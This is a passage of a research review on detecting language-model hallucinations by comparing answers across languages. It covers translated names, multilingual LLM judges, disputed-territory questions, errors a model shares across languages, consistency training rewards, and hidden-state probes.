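In an appendix, Piratla and colleagues tested how much of the accuracy lost between languages is due to names. They restored the names in translated ECLeKTic questions to their source-language form and left everything else in the target language. A Hebrew version of a Hindi question, for example, would keep its names in Hindi script. Restoring the names recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models had lost between the source and target languages. The remaining difference was not statistically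 significant, although with only 384 original questions the test could easily miss a small one.

The gain suggests that the model knows the fact but doesn't recognise the name in its new form, though some of the gain may come from a hint about the source language. A name in Hindi script indicates that the fact probably comes from an Indian source, and Goldman and colleagues found that naming the source language in the prompt was enough to improve recall. Piratla and colleagues guarded against such hints elsewhere. When they added translations of a question to the prompt, they left out any in the source language's script. Writing the names in a third script here would have helped to separate the effect of recognition from that of the hint.

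Developers can't easily tell which names are safe to translate. Across six languages with different scripts, the number of languages in which a name appears on the web poorly predicted the number in which the model answered correctly. But it is easy to keep all names in their source form, and translations between languages that share an alphabet often do so anyway.

This result also complicates the explanation that the model's most common answer is the same in both languages and its target-language answers just vary more. An unfamiliar spelling could cause that variation by making it harder for the model to identify the right person or place. If so, restoring the original name would reduce false alarms with less computation than collecting ten answers in the target language.

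### Judges that reject matching answers

A program can compare two answers exactly when both are years, but most answers need a judge that understands both languages. Piratla and colleagues found their automatic judge largely accurate in English and slightly less accurate in other languages, so they repeated their main tests on questions whose answer is a year.

In *Shared Doubt*, a paper mainly about a method for estimating confidence, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) report a more detailed check. They used GPT-4.1 and its smaller version to mark answers in six languages against reference answers. Two native speakers of each language then marked 50 of the same answers. The table excludes answers that the two speakers marked differently. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last column is calculated from the reported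 rates.

| Language | Agreement with the speakers (kappa) | Right answers that the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.83 | 3 of 22 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | 4 of 19 |
| Polish | 0.81 | 4 of 18 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 4 of 16 |
| French | 0.75 | 3 of 15 |
| Japanese | 0.65 | 5 of 13 |

Agreement was lowest in Japanese, but the difference was only a few answers and could be chance. The judge made 27 errors on 279 answers, and 23 of them were correct answers marked wrong. A cross-lingual judge with the same bias would mostly report false conflicts rather than miss real ones.

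Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges only right answers, in up to about 18 languages per task, so every rejection was an error. GPT-4o rejected 8% of the answers to questions about a supplied passage and 15% of the answers to mathematics problems. The paper's main result is an average kappa of about 0.3 between verdicts in different languages, but this understates how often the verdicts matched. When a judge accepts nearly every answer, most of its verdicts would match by chance, so a few scattered rejections lower kappa sharply. On the passage questions, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of only 0.14, yet its accuracy of 98% implies that its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time. The same calculation gives about 91% for GPT-4o, whose kappa on those questions was 0.37. A detector that compared GPT-4o's verdicts in two languages would therefore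 have flagged about 9% of these right answers.

Both studies asked the judge to mark one answer at a time. Deciding whether answers in two languages match is a different task. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to it by having GPT-4o compare parts of long English answers with the corresponding parts in another language. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.71 for Chinese, 0.66 for Turkish and 0.50 for German. German has far more training text than Turkish, so a shortage of text can't explain the lower German figure. Different people annotated each language, and some may have been stricter than others.

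Language-model judges don't always do worse outside English. In *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), a small model trained to judge truthfulness agreed with people about equally well in every language tested. But researchers often don't check this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mention language-model judges, of which only 33 concern multilingual work or low-resource languages. In those 33, researchers tended to trust the judge too much, and most used only one. Judges newer than GPT-4.1 may well make fewer errors, but a developer would still have to test them in the languages concerned.

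### What a small error rate costs

Even rare judging errors matter, because most pairs of answers from a good model truly match. In the best case, the earlier model with 90% accuracy in the source language and 88% in the target gives matching answers to 880 of 1,000 questions. The detector then raises 100 correct flags and 20 false alarms, for a precision of 83%.

Now suppose that the judge wrongly reports a difference in 5% of the 880 matching pairs. That adds 44 false alarms:

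precision = 100 / (100 + 20 + 44) = 61%

The judge now causes more than twice as many false alarms as the model's weakness in the target language does. A judge error rate of only 2.3% would cause as many as that weakness.

Faulty translation of the questions has a similar effect. If it lowers target accuracy from 88% to 84%, precision falls to 62.5% even with a perfect judge. With both problems together it is 50%:

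precision = 100 / (100 + 60 + 42) = 50%

Judge errors reduce precision more as models improve, because there are fewer wrong answers to find and more matching pairs to misjudge. For a model that is 97% accurate in the source language and 96% in the target, best-case precision is 75% with a perfect judge but 34% if the judge errs on 5% of matching pairs.

Comparing several pairs of answers per question can reduce false alarms. Rowen searches when at least three of six pairs conflict. If the judge erred independently on 5% of matching pairs, it would trigger a search by mistake on about 0.2% of questions. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that doesn't match *Firenze* with Florence will probably fail on all six pairs, and so will a translator that always gets the same name wrong.

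### Questions with more than one defensible answer

Even with perfect translation and judging, answers in different languages would still conflict when the correct answer depends on who is asking or where. For example, one country's health guidelines might recommend a screening test from age 40 and another's from age 50. A model that gives each country's recommended age in that country's language is not hallucinating, and users might be worse off if it gave everyone the same age.

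Schlicht and colleagues compared four models' answers to health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. They split each answer into five parts and had GPT-4o compare each part with the English version. The direct answer was inconsistent in 15% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and language, and the part on guidelines and evidence was inconsistent in 38% to 78%. These figures overstate contradiction because a missing part also counted as inconsistent, and Turkish answers often left out guidelines and professional advice entirely.

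The researchers note that online health information reflects national policies, but they didn't test whether the differences between answers followed national guidance. Some differences probably had other causes, because the English answers often gave different years and quantities from those in the other languages, and a detail such as a study's publication year doesn't depend on the country. A detector for health questions would do better to compare checkable details like these than whole recommendations.

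Disputed territories provide a more systematic test. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduces BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 territories in 49 languages. Each question asks which claimant a territory belongs to, once in English and once in each claimant's language. To avoid bias from the translation program, the researchers translated one question template per language and filled in the names from a dictionary.

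GPT-4 named the country in control of a disputed territory about 77% of the time when asked in that country's language, but only 63% in the languages of the other claimants. When asked about Crimea, it answered Russia in Russian and Ukraine in Ukrainian. Neither answer looks like a random guess. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, while most countries regard it as part of Ukraine, and in both languages the model also mentioned the other side of the dispute. "Belongs to" in the question could mean control or legal right, and the language seems to have tipped the model towards one meaning.

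The researchers then told GPT-4 to answer as a United Nations peacekeeper. The 14-point gap fell to about 7 points, and the model answered "Ukraine" in both languages. When it was told to answer as a citizen of the claimant country, the gap grew to about 20 points. The size of these changes suggests that much of the conflict came from how the model interpreted the question rather than from missing facts.

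Later tests show that asking in a country's language doesn't reliably produce that country's position. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), questions in Korean about East Asian disputes often drew answers that favoured Korea, but questions in Japanese rarely drew answers that favoured Japan. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's self-government, so the scores measure agreement with one position in the dispute. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English. The results also show a limit of comparing languages, because a detector that looks only for disagreement would treat GPT-5.2, which passed all ten questions in both languages, the same as Qwen3 Max, which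 failed all ten in both.

Current models' answers still vary with the language, but perhaps more in degree than in direction. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and negative in every language. A check that recorded only which side the models favoured overall would have found no conflict. The statements were mostly matters of opinion. The translations were checked for consistency only automatically, so some of the variation may come from differences in translation.

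Ordinary wording, like politics, can make the right answer depend on the language. Asked in English to name the brother of a composer who had one older and one younger brother, a model may name the older. A translator working into Chinese will often have to choose between the words for "older brother" and "younger brother". If it chooses "younger brother", the model names the other brother, and both answers are right. Switching to a different kind of detector doesn't avoid the problem. Goloburda and colleagues found that all 16 methods they tested became worse at choosing which answers to reject when questions had several acceptable answers. Asking the model to state its confidence got worse by the most, falling from 0.61 to 0.26 on a scale where 0 is random choice.

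In all these cases, users can learn from the disagreement that the answer depends on a country, a standpoint or a reading of the question, which a single answer would not show. The system could give both answers and explain the difference, or ask the user which one they need, but it should not withhold the answer.

To tell such a conflict from a fabrication, a system can make the question more specific and ask it again in both languages. For example, "Who controls Crimea?" leaves less room for disagreement than "Who does Crimea belong to?", and "What do German guidelines recommend?" should have the same answer in Turkish as in German. If the answers then agree, the original question probably caused the conflict; otherwise, an error is more likely.

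### Controls and what they leave uncorrected

Researchers have four main ways to reduce or measure the noise from translation and judging:

| Control | What it deals with | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation of the questions | Most machine-translation errors | Human mistakes, and words without an exact equivalent |
| Names in their source form | Unfamiliar or wrong spellings | Errors elsewhere in the question, and hints about where the fact comes from |
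| Short answers in a standard form | Differences in wording, units, date format and detail | Conversion errors, and questions that need a long answer |
| A re-translation baseline | Measures how many conflicts translation causes | Errors that the translator reverses on the way back |

Human translation works for a test set but not for a live system, which has to translate each question as it arrives. The other three methods can run automatically.

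Short answers work best if the prompt asks for them. Kyriakou and colleagues told their models to reply with only a date, a number or a number with its unit where the question called for one. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* used a separate step to convert open-ended answers into a standard English form. This makes "Firenze" and "Florence" the same answer, but a conversion mistake can create a false disagreement or hide a real one. Of the 5,237 questions that Kyriakou and colleagues kept from the multilingual dataset MKQA, about 28% ask for a date or a number, so their answers can be compared mechanically. The rest ask for names or short phrases and still need a judge.

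For a re-translation baseline, a researcher translates each English question into Portuguese and back, then asks the model the resulting question. If the answers change more often than when the model is asked the original question twice, translation has altered some of the questions. The baseline can miss a badly translated name, because the translator may restore the original spelling when translating back into English.

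*Mind the Gap... or Not?* used a more selective version. Whenever most of the strong models failed on a translated question, the researchers retranslated it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and checked whether the models could now solve it. This finds serious errors efficiently, but it misses mistranslated questions that most of the models still answered correctly. Some of the improvement could also occur because another model's translations are easier for models to process.

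None of the four controls measures the judge's own error rate. A researcher could measure it by taking a dataset with reference answers in several languages, giving the judge the same answer in two of them, and counting how often it reports a difference. The measured rate for each pair of languages would replace the 5% assumed in the calculation above.

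## When every language gives the same wrong answer

Better translation and judging can remove false conflicts, but neither can expose an error that a model makes in every language. For example, a model may answer "the Great Wall of China" when asked which human-made structure people can see from the Moon with the naked eye. No structure is visible from that distance, but people repeat the claim in many languages. If the model gives the same answer in English, Spanish and Chinese, a detector that looks for disagreement will miss the error. A user who takes agreement as confirmation will trust the false answer more.

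### How one error reaches several languages

The Great Wall error would come from training text, where the same falsehood is common in each language. Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions may also explain why a model repeats an error in every sample within one language. Another possible cause they give is bias from later supervised training, but they tested neither explanation.

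An error can also spread inside the model. Multilingual models seem to work mainly through English, so a wrong intermediate answer in English, one of the failures Lu and colleagues describe, can end up in every language. If a model retrieves 1947 for the imaginary bridge that opened in 1931, then converts that date into Portuguese, Hindi and Chinese, all its answers agree. Portuguese web pages with the right date make no difference if the model never draws on them. Retrieving facts through a shared representation therefore prevents false alarms about correct facts, but it also hides errors from a check based on disagreement.

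Some errors arise even when the training text contains no false statements. A model that answers questions about capitals by giving the country's largest city will name Sydney as the capital of Australia in any language, because the shortcut depends on the type of question rather than the language it is asked in.

### The limit on recall

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong in the source language and repeats 100 of those errors in the target language. Comparing the answers can catch at most the other 100, so recall cannot exceed 50%. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the repeated errors agree perfectly, and a threshold that flags them also flags every right answer on which the languages agree.

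Even with no false alarms, the 900 unflagged answers would include 100 errors. Agreement would raise the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 89%, which is useful but far from proof.

In general, if a share s of the wrong source answers recur in the target language, then

recall ≤ 1 − s

AUROC ≤ 1 − s/2

The second limit arises because AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ranking. At best, an error that differs between languages ranks above every right answer, and an error that recurs across languages ties with the right answers. If half of the errors recur (s = 0.5), AUROC cannot exceed 0.75, however well the model knows the target language.

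Adding a third language exposes a repeated error only if the model answers differently in that language. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in two languages to 100 questions. If each error had an independent 50% chance of recurring in the third language, about 50 would remain hidden. If most of them came from a worldwide misconception or a wrong intermediate answer in English, perhaps 90 would remain hidden.

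### The same wrong answer in Chinese and English

The best available counts come from business reasoning. *FIRMCORE* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models short profiles of two firms and asked whether the profiles supported a possible collaboration. If so, the model also had to give the collaboration's strength and type, and say which firm would supply the other. An answer counted as right only if every field was right. The test has 2,805 pairs of firms, with profiles written in Chinese and translated into English.

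The researchers report how often six of the models gave the same wrong answer in both languages. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, for a detector that flags a Chinese answer whenever the English one differs. For a yes-or-no detector like this, AUROC is the average of recall and the share of right answers left unflagged.

| Model | Both right | Same wrong answer | Different wrong answers | Wrong Chinese answers caught | AUROC |
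|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.8% | 21.5% | 12.6% | 44% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 54.6% | 25.0% | 9.8% | 41% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 49.7% | 26.2% | 13.7% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 35.6% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 55% | 0.71 |
| Gemma3-12B | 11.3% | 38.8% | 43.3% | 54% | 0.66 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 1.2% | 6.3% | 85.2% | 93% | 0.59 |

When Gemma3-12B was wrong in both languages, it gave the same wrong answer about 47% of the time, and comparing the answers would miss all of those cases. For the three Qwen models in the table, the figure was between 63% and 72%. The high recall for Llama3.2-3B doesn't show that the detector works well, because the model was wrong 95% of the time in Chinese and answered so erratically that the detector would also have flagged three quarters of its few correct answers.

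By the same calculation, the share of wrong Chinese answers that recurred in English ranged from 7% to 60% across all 17 models. It was highest for the three models that were most accurate in Chinese. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern within one language, where larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

Many of the shared errors seem to come from a shortcut, which is to infer a collaboration from overlapping businesses. When two firms' profiles did not support a collaboration, the models found one 68% of the time. One such pair was a telecommunications company and a maker of network equipment, whose businesses overlap but whose profiles mention no specific need that the other could meet. At least one model made this error on all but one of the 1,837 unsupported pairs, and on nearly all of those, three or more models did. Checking answers with a second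 model might therefore help less here than on trivia and science questions, where Tan and colleagues found that a different model seldom repeated the same error.

Some of the disagreement between Chinese and English may also be unrelated to language. In another experiment, Du and colleagues reran nine models on the Chinese set after reversing the order of the firms in 427 pairs. Their figures imply that Qwen3.7-Plus changed about 17% of its answers on the pairs whose order stayed the same, compared with 24% when the language changed. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 49% and 45%. Such large changes are surprising at temperature 0, so a setting may have differed between the runs. If the changes instead reflect ordinary variation between runs, a second Chinese run might have exposed many of the same errors as the English one.

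These percentages do not carry over directly to closed-book questions. The profiles supply the information, so the models don't have to recall facts. There are also only 31 valid answers, so both languages are more likely to give the same wrong answer than they would be with names or dates. Some of these shared "wrong" answers may also be defensible, since the first two annotators agreed on the complete label for only 69% of pairs.

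### Counts from other question sets

There seem to be no comparable figures for open-ended, closed-book questions. Sun and colleagues compared written reasoning across languages, pairing English answers with Chinese or Spanish ones on tests of academic knowledge, common sense and science. Of 11,401 pairs of matching answers, 225 (about 2%) were wrong. But the study included only questions answered correctly in at least two other languages, which excludes errors shared by every language, such as a worldwide misconception. The 2% is also a share of matching answers rather than of wrong ones, so it gives no estimate of recall.

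Sun and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning could reveal errors when the answers matched. The quarter of matching pairs with the least similar reasoning contained 44% of the shared errors, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A reviewer could start with that quarter, but only about 3.5% of its pairs would be wrong. Most of the difference disappeared when they compared questions of similar difficulty, so dissimilar reasoning appears mainly to indicate that a question is hard.

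### Rewarding right answers in every language

Training a model to answer consistently across languages could make its errors more alike as well as its right answers. *PolyFact* introduces a dataset of 58,807 facts from Wikidata, an open database, as multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. It also introduces a training method. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and each attempt consists of one answer in every language. The reward for an attempt is

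R = Σ r_ℓ + bonus

where r_ℓ is 1 for a right answer in language ℓ, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for an answer that isn't among the options. The bonus is 1 if all 12 answers are right. A perfect attempt therefore earns 13, six right answers and six wrong options earn 6, and the same wrong option in all 12 languages earns nothing. The training favours attempts that score above the others, so it gives the model no direct incentive to share errors.

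The researchers compared this reward with DCO, a method from *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* that brings a model's answer probabilities in different languages closer together. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each: OLMo-2, whose training text was mostly English, and the more multilingual Qwen2.5. They counted the facts each model got right in all 12 languages and the facts it got consistently wrong, which presumably means it chose the same wrong option in every language.

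| Model | Training | Accuracy, high-resource languages | Consistently right | Consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | None added | 46.7% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| OLMo-2 | PolyFact reward | 49.4% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| OLMo-2 | DCO | 47.6% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | None added | 54.2% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | PolyFact reward | 59.4% | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | DCO | 59.4% | 11.8% | 3.0% |

The PolyFact reward increased the number of facts that Qwen2.5 got right in every language without increasing the number it got wrong in every language, as better sharing of knowledge should. DCO increased both numbers. In OLMo-2, consistent errors almost tripled while accuracy barely changed.

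Agreement nevertheless became a slightly better sign of a correct answer after DCO. Of the facts on which OLMo-2's answers agreed in all 12 languages, it got 53% right before DCO and 61% afterwards. But if the consistently wrong answers do match, comparing its English answer with the other 11 would have missed about 6% of its wrong English answers before DCO and 15% afterwards.

Requiring all 12 languages to agree is an extremely strict standard. Before the extra training, OLMo-2 scored about 26% in Arabic and Bengali, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Guesses in those two languages can hide agreement that may exist among the others. The shared-error rate between English and Spanish, for example, is probably much higher than 1.5%, and it could have changed by a different amount.

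On Global-MMLU, a harder test of general knowledge, OLMo-2's consistent errors also rose with the PolyFact reward, from 1.0% to 2.5%. Consistently right answers rose only from 3.8% to 4.0%, and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the method can make answers more consistent without making them more accurate. However, the increase in consistent errors amounts to about six of 400 questions, so it could be due to chance.

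The results for CM-Align, another method in the comparison, are the clearest evidence of the risk of relying on English. CM-Align trains a model to follow its English behaviour in other languages. With Qwen2.5, it raised consistent errors on Global-MMLU from 1.2% to 4.0% and lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. The increase also involves a small number of questions, but these results are what one would expect if English errors spread to other languages.

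The PolyFact reward may also increase reliance on English. After training, OLMo-2 had 38% more neurons that responded mainly to English, and about a third fewer for Bengali and Swahili. The researchers suggest that the training pushes the model towards its most stable language. They measured how often neurons were active but did not alter them, so they cannot say whether the change affected the answers. The number of shared errors on PolyFact did not rise.

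Errors in the training data are another risk, because a reward based on a faulty answer key trains the model to give the same wrong answer in 12 languages. In a final check of the 2,523 test questions, the researchers dropped 484 that likely had defects, but they appear to have checked the training questions less thoroughly. They warn that better recall across languages may also spread false or biased associations.

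### Rewarding agreement without an answer key

A reward that ignores correctness carries a more direct risk. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, start with 1,000 English mathematics problems and have the model translate them itself. The model then answers each problem 32 times in each language. An answer y earns

R(y) = ln q(y)

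where q(y) is the share of all answers, across all languages, that equal y. The best possible reward is 0, which every answer earns if they are all the same.

Suppose a developer applied this to the imaginary bridge in ten languages, and 240 of the 320 answers were 1947 and the other 80 were 1931, the correct date. Each wrong answer would score ln 0.75 = −0.29 and each correct one ln 0.25 = −1.39, so the training would push every language towards 1947. If 1931 had been the more common answer, the training would have favoured it instead.

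On mathematics, the majority was evidently right often enough for training to improve accuracy. Average accuracy on MGSM, a multilingual set of math problems, rose from 55.2% to 76.9% for Qwen2.5-14B, from 44.2% to 59.3% for the 7B model and from 33.1% to 40.9% for the 1.5B model. The 7B model's answers also agreed more often, both within and across languages. The entropy of the models' output fell during training, which would also leave less variation for a single-language check to measure.

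Stable errors also became less common, which counts against the idea that training only made the model repeat its mistakes more consistently. After a vote among 32 answers in the same language, the 14B model was wrong on 38.7% of problems before training and 20.5% afterwards. However, the votes were separate for each language, so they don't show whether the remaining errors were shared across languages.

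For the 7B model, a version that rewarded agreement with the English answers alone had an average accuracy of 61.0%, slightly better than the 59.6% for the version that used all languages. That makes sense because the model was much better at mathematics in English. But its English answers were wrong about 21% of the time before training, and on those problems the reward would have encouraged the model to repeat the English mistake in other languages.

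Elhady and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and science reasoning but not on factual recall. Their results, like the gains from voting on mathematics problems, may not extend to it. A misconception such as the one about the Great Wall could easily be the most common answer in every language.

### Telling shared knowledge from shared errors

A rise in agreement can leave a detector in very different states. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions in two languages, and training raises agreement from 60% to 75% in one of two ways:

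| | Before training | Knowledge shared better | Errors shared more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 500 | 650 | 500 |
| Only the source right | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Only the target right | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Same wrong answer | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| Different wrong answers | 250 | 180 | 100 |
| Precision | 75% | 84% | 60% |
| Recall | 75% | 68% | 38% |

If training improves how knowledge is shared across languages, the detector raises fewer false alarms and its flags become more reliable. Recall still falls a little, because training corrects errors that the detector could have caught but not the 100 repeated ones. If training only makes errors more alike, accuracy doesn't change but the detector loses half its recall. Real training can do both at once, as DCO did, so shared errors can increase even when accuracy improves.

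Researchers can separate the two effects by counting these five outcomes for each pair of languages, before and after training, and checking whether wrong answers match. *PolyFact* reports similar counts for all 12 languages together, but not for pairs or for open answers. Elhady and colleagues report accuracy and agreement separately, so readers can't tell how much of the new agreement is on wrong answers. But they collected 32 answers per language to MGSM problems with known solutions, so they could count the outcomes without running the model again.

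## How disagreement compares with detectors that need only one answer

Checking an answer in a second language takes at least three extra requests: one to translate the question, one to answer it and one to compare the answers. Rowen's full language check takes about 27 requests. Other detectors read the answer once, or score it from the model's internal activity while the model is writing. The extra requests make sense only if disagreement catches errors that these detectors miss, or if a developer can't use them.

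### How a probe reads a model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses hidden states to estimate whether an answer is right. Training one takes three steps:

1. The model answers hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers.
2. A program marks each answer right or wrong and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
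3. The classifier learns to separate the two groups.

Once trained, the probe can score a new answer with little extra computation, because the model computes its hidden states anyway. But only someone who runs the model can read those states. Customers who use a closed model through its provider usually receive only text, which is enough for a disagreement check but not for a probe.

### Detection in low-resource languages

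*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, from January 2026, compared a probe with semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. The researchers tested four Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in up to five languages. They used about 2,500 questions of each type and trained a separate probe for each model, language and question type on 80% of them. The probe read the final layer at the first token of the answer. These are averages over the four models:

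| Questions | Measure | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of places | Model accuracy | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Capitals of places | Probe AUROC | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Country of a place | Model accuracy | 78% | 51% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Country of a place | Probe AUROC | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Humanities exams | Model accuracy | 66% | 56% | 46% | 42% | not tested |
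| Humanities exams | Probe AUROC | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | not tested |

On questions about capitals, the model's accuracy fell by 51 percentage points between English and Urdu, while the probe's AUROC fell by only 9 points on a 100-point scale. Comparing these drops directly somewhat understates the probe's decline, because chance AUROC is 50 on that scale. Measured as a lead over chance, the probe's AUROC fell by about a third, compared with a two-thirds fall in the model's correct answers. On the multiple-choice humanities questions, the drops in Bengali were much closer, at 24 points for accuracy and 17 for AUROC.

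Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, found a similar weakness on translated exam questions. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigns to its chosen option. In all eight model families they tested, this measure's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.16 lower outside English than in English.

In the January study, the probe had a higher average AUROC than both sampling methods in every language and on every question type. On capitals in Urdu, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.67 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.59 for semantic entropy. But the probe was trained on about 2,000 labeled answers to questions of the same form, and the sampling methods were not. The SelfCheckGPT variant also compared word sequences instead of meanings. On the country questions, a probe might score higher just by learning that a common answer such as "United States" is usually right.

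### Training in one language and testing in another

Marked answers are scarce in many languages, so a probe would be more useful if it could learn from English and work elsewhere. In the January study it mostly couldn't. This table covers a variant of the probe that reads the output of the model's attention mechanism:

| Questions | Training language | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
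| Capitals | Same as the test | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Capitals | English | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Science exams | Same as the test | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 | not tested |
| Science exams | English | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 | not tested |

Training on all five languages together brought the capitals results back to between 0.67 and 0.72. The researchers explain the failure with a toy example. Suppose a hidden state is a single number that is near 5 for right answers and −5 for wrong ones in English, but near −10 for right answers and 10 for wrong ones in Urdu. A cut-off at zero separates right from wrong perfectly in both languages, but the English rule that positive numbers mean right answers misclassifies every Urdu answer.

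Kyriakou and colleagues had much more success with a probe trained only on French. It takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers at the last token of the answer. On open questions from MKQA, its AUROC with Llama 3.1 8B was 0.82 in French and between 0.74 and 0.78 in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. Probes trained on those languages scored at most 0.05 higher. With Qwen3 8B, the French probe scored 0.82 in Spanish and 0.80 in Russian but only 0.64 in Japanese, which was 0.23 below a probe trained on Japanese.

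The ranking of answers carried over across languages better than the confidence scores. For Llama in Japanese, the French probe's AUROC was 0.77, but its confidence differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points. Only 14% of the Japanese answers were right, so its confidence scores must have been far too high. A cut-off chosen in French would let many Japanese errors through, so a developer would need some marked Japanese answers to choose a better one.

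An even simpler score, the average probability that Qwen3 8B gave the tokens of its own answer, did about as well. Its AUROC on the same questions was 0.81 in Spanish, 0.79 in Russian and 0.81 in Japanese. The score requires no training or extra requests, only access to token probabilities, which some providers of closed models supply. A cross-lingual check should beat this score before anyone pays for the extra requests.

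### Arabic, French, Bangla and Amharic

Whether a probe transfers also depends on the model. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six models on 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and Arabic. Its detector uses token probabilities and how hidden states and attention change from layer to layer. GPT-4o graded the answers.

| Model | English only | Arabic only | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
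|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The detector's performance barely dropped with Phi-4-mini, but with SILMA-9B it was worse than chance in both directions. SILMA and ALLaM are the two models built mainly for Arabic, and Alansari and colleagues suggest that such models represent the two languages less similarly. With only about 193 test questions, each AUROC could be off by 0.07 or more, so the smaller differences mean little. The researchers also rescaled the features separately in each language, which requires a batch of unmarked answers in the target language. This made the test slightly easier than applying an English detector to a single Arabic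 answer.

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports much higher figures. Its detector follows hidden states through the layers of Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B and combines several classifiers. With Mistral on HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated answers, its AUROC was 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bangla and 0.79 in Amharic. On a set built from TriviaQA, the figures were 0.98, 0.96, 0.88 and 0.76.

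But Mistral hadn't generated the answers it was given. For the TriviaQA set, Alvi and colleagues paired each question with its reference answer and with a wrong answer from the small model Gemma-2-2B, then translated everything. The detector could therefore have learned to distinguish reference answers from Gemma's by their style, which wouldn't help it find Mistral's own errors. The results are also weak evidence that a detector can transfer from English. Alvi and colleagues describe the method as needing no "language-specific fine-tuning", but that refers to the language model, which they left unchanged, not to the classifiers applied to it.

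### Why the transfer results conflict

Distance between languages explains some of the losses, such as Qwen's in Japanese, but it can't explain why the January study's English probe did so badly on capitals in German. A more likely reason is that the probe used only the final layer. Zhou and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer into a probability for the model's chosen option. These probabilities matched accuracy best at the final layer in English, but several layers earlier in most other languages. Kyriakou and colleagues likewise found that their probe got worse without the middle layers and sometimes improved without the later ones.

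The form of the answer probably matters too, because the same final-layer probe transferred fairly well on exam questions, where the first token of the answer is a letter from A to D in every language. For questions about capital cities, the first token is the start of a name, often in another script. Since the final layer prepares the next token, a probe trained on English names may rely on features of English words. Retraining the probe on the middle layers, with the same questions about capital cities, would test both explanations.

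### Reading the answer with a separate model

A separate, smaller model can also check the finished text without access to hidden states. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) introduces PsiloQA, a dataset for training such models in 14 languages. GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia passages, 24 language models answered them without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported words. The training set has 63,792 answers, and the marking cost about $535.

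The researchers then trained mmBERT, a multilingual encoder (a model that processes text but doesn't generate it) with 307 million parameters. They compared it with three methods based on the answering model's token probabilities, using average precision, which is high when the words a detector scores as most suspect are the ones GPT-4o marked. mmBERT beat the best of the three methods in every language, by margins ranging from 7 points out of 100 in Finnish to 36 in Catalan.

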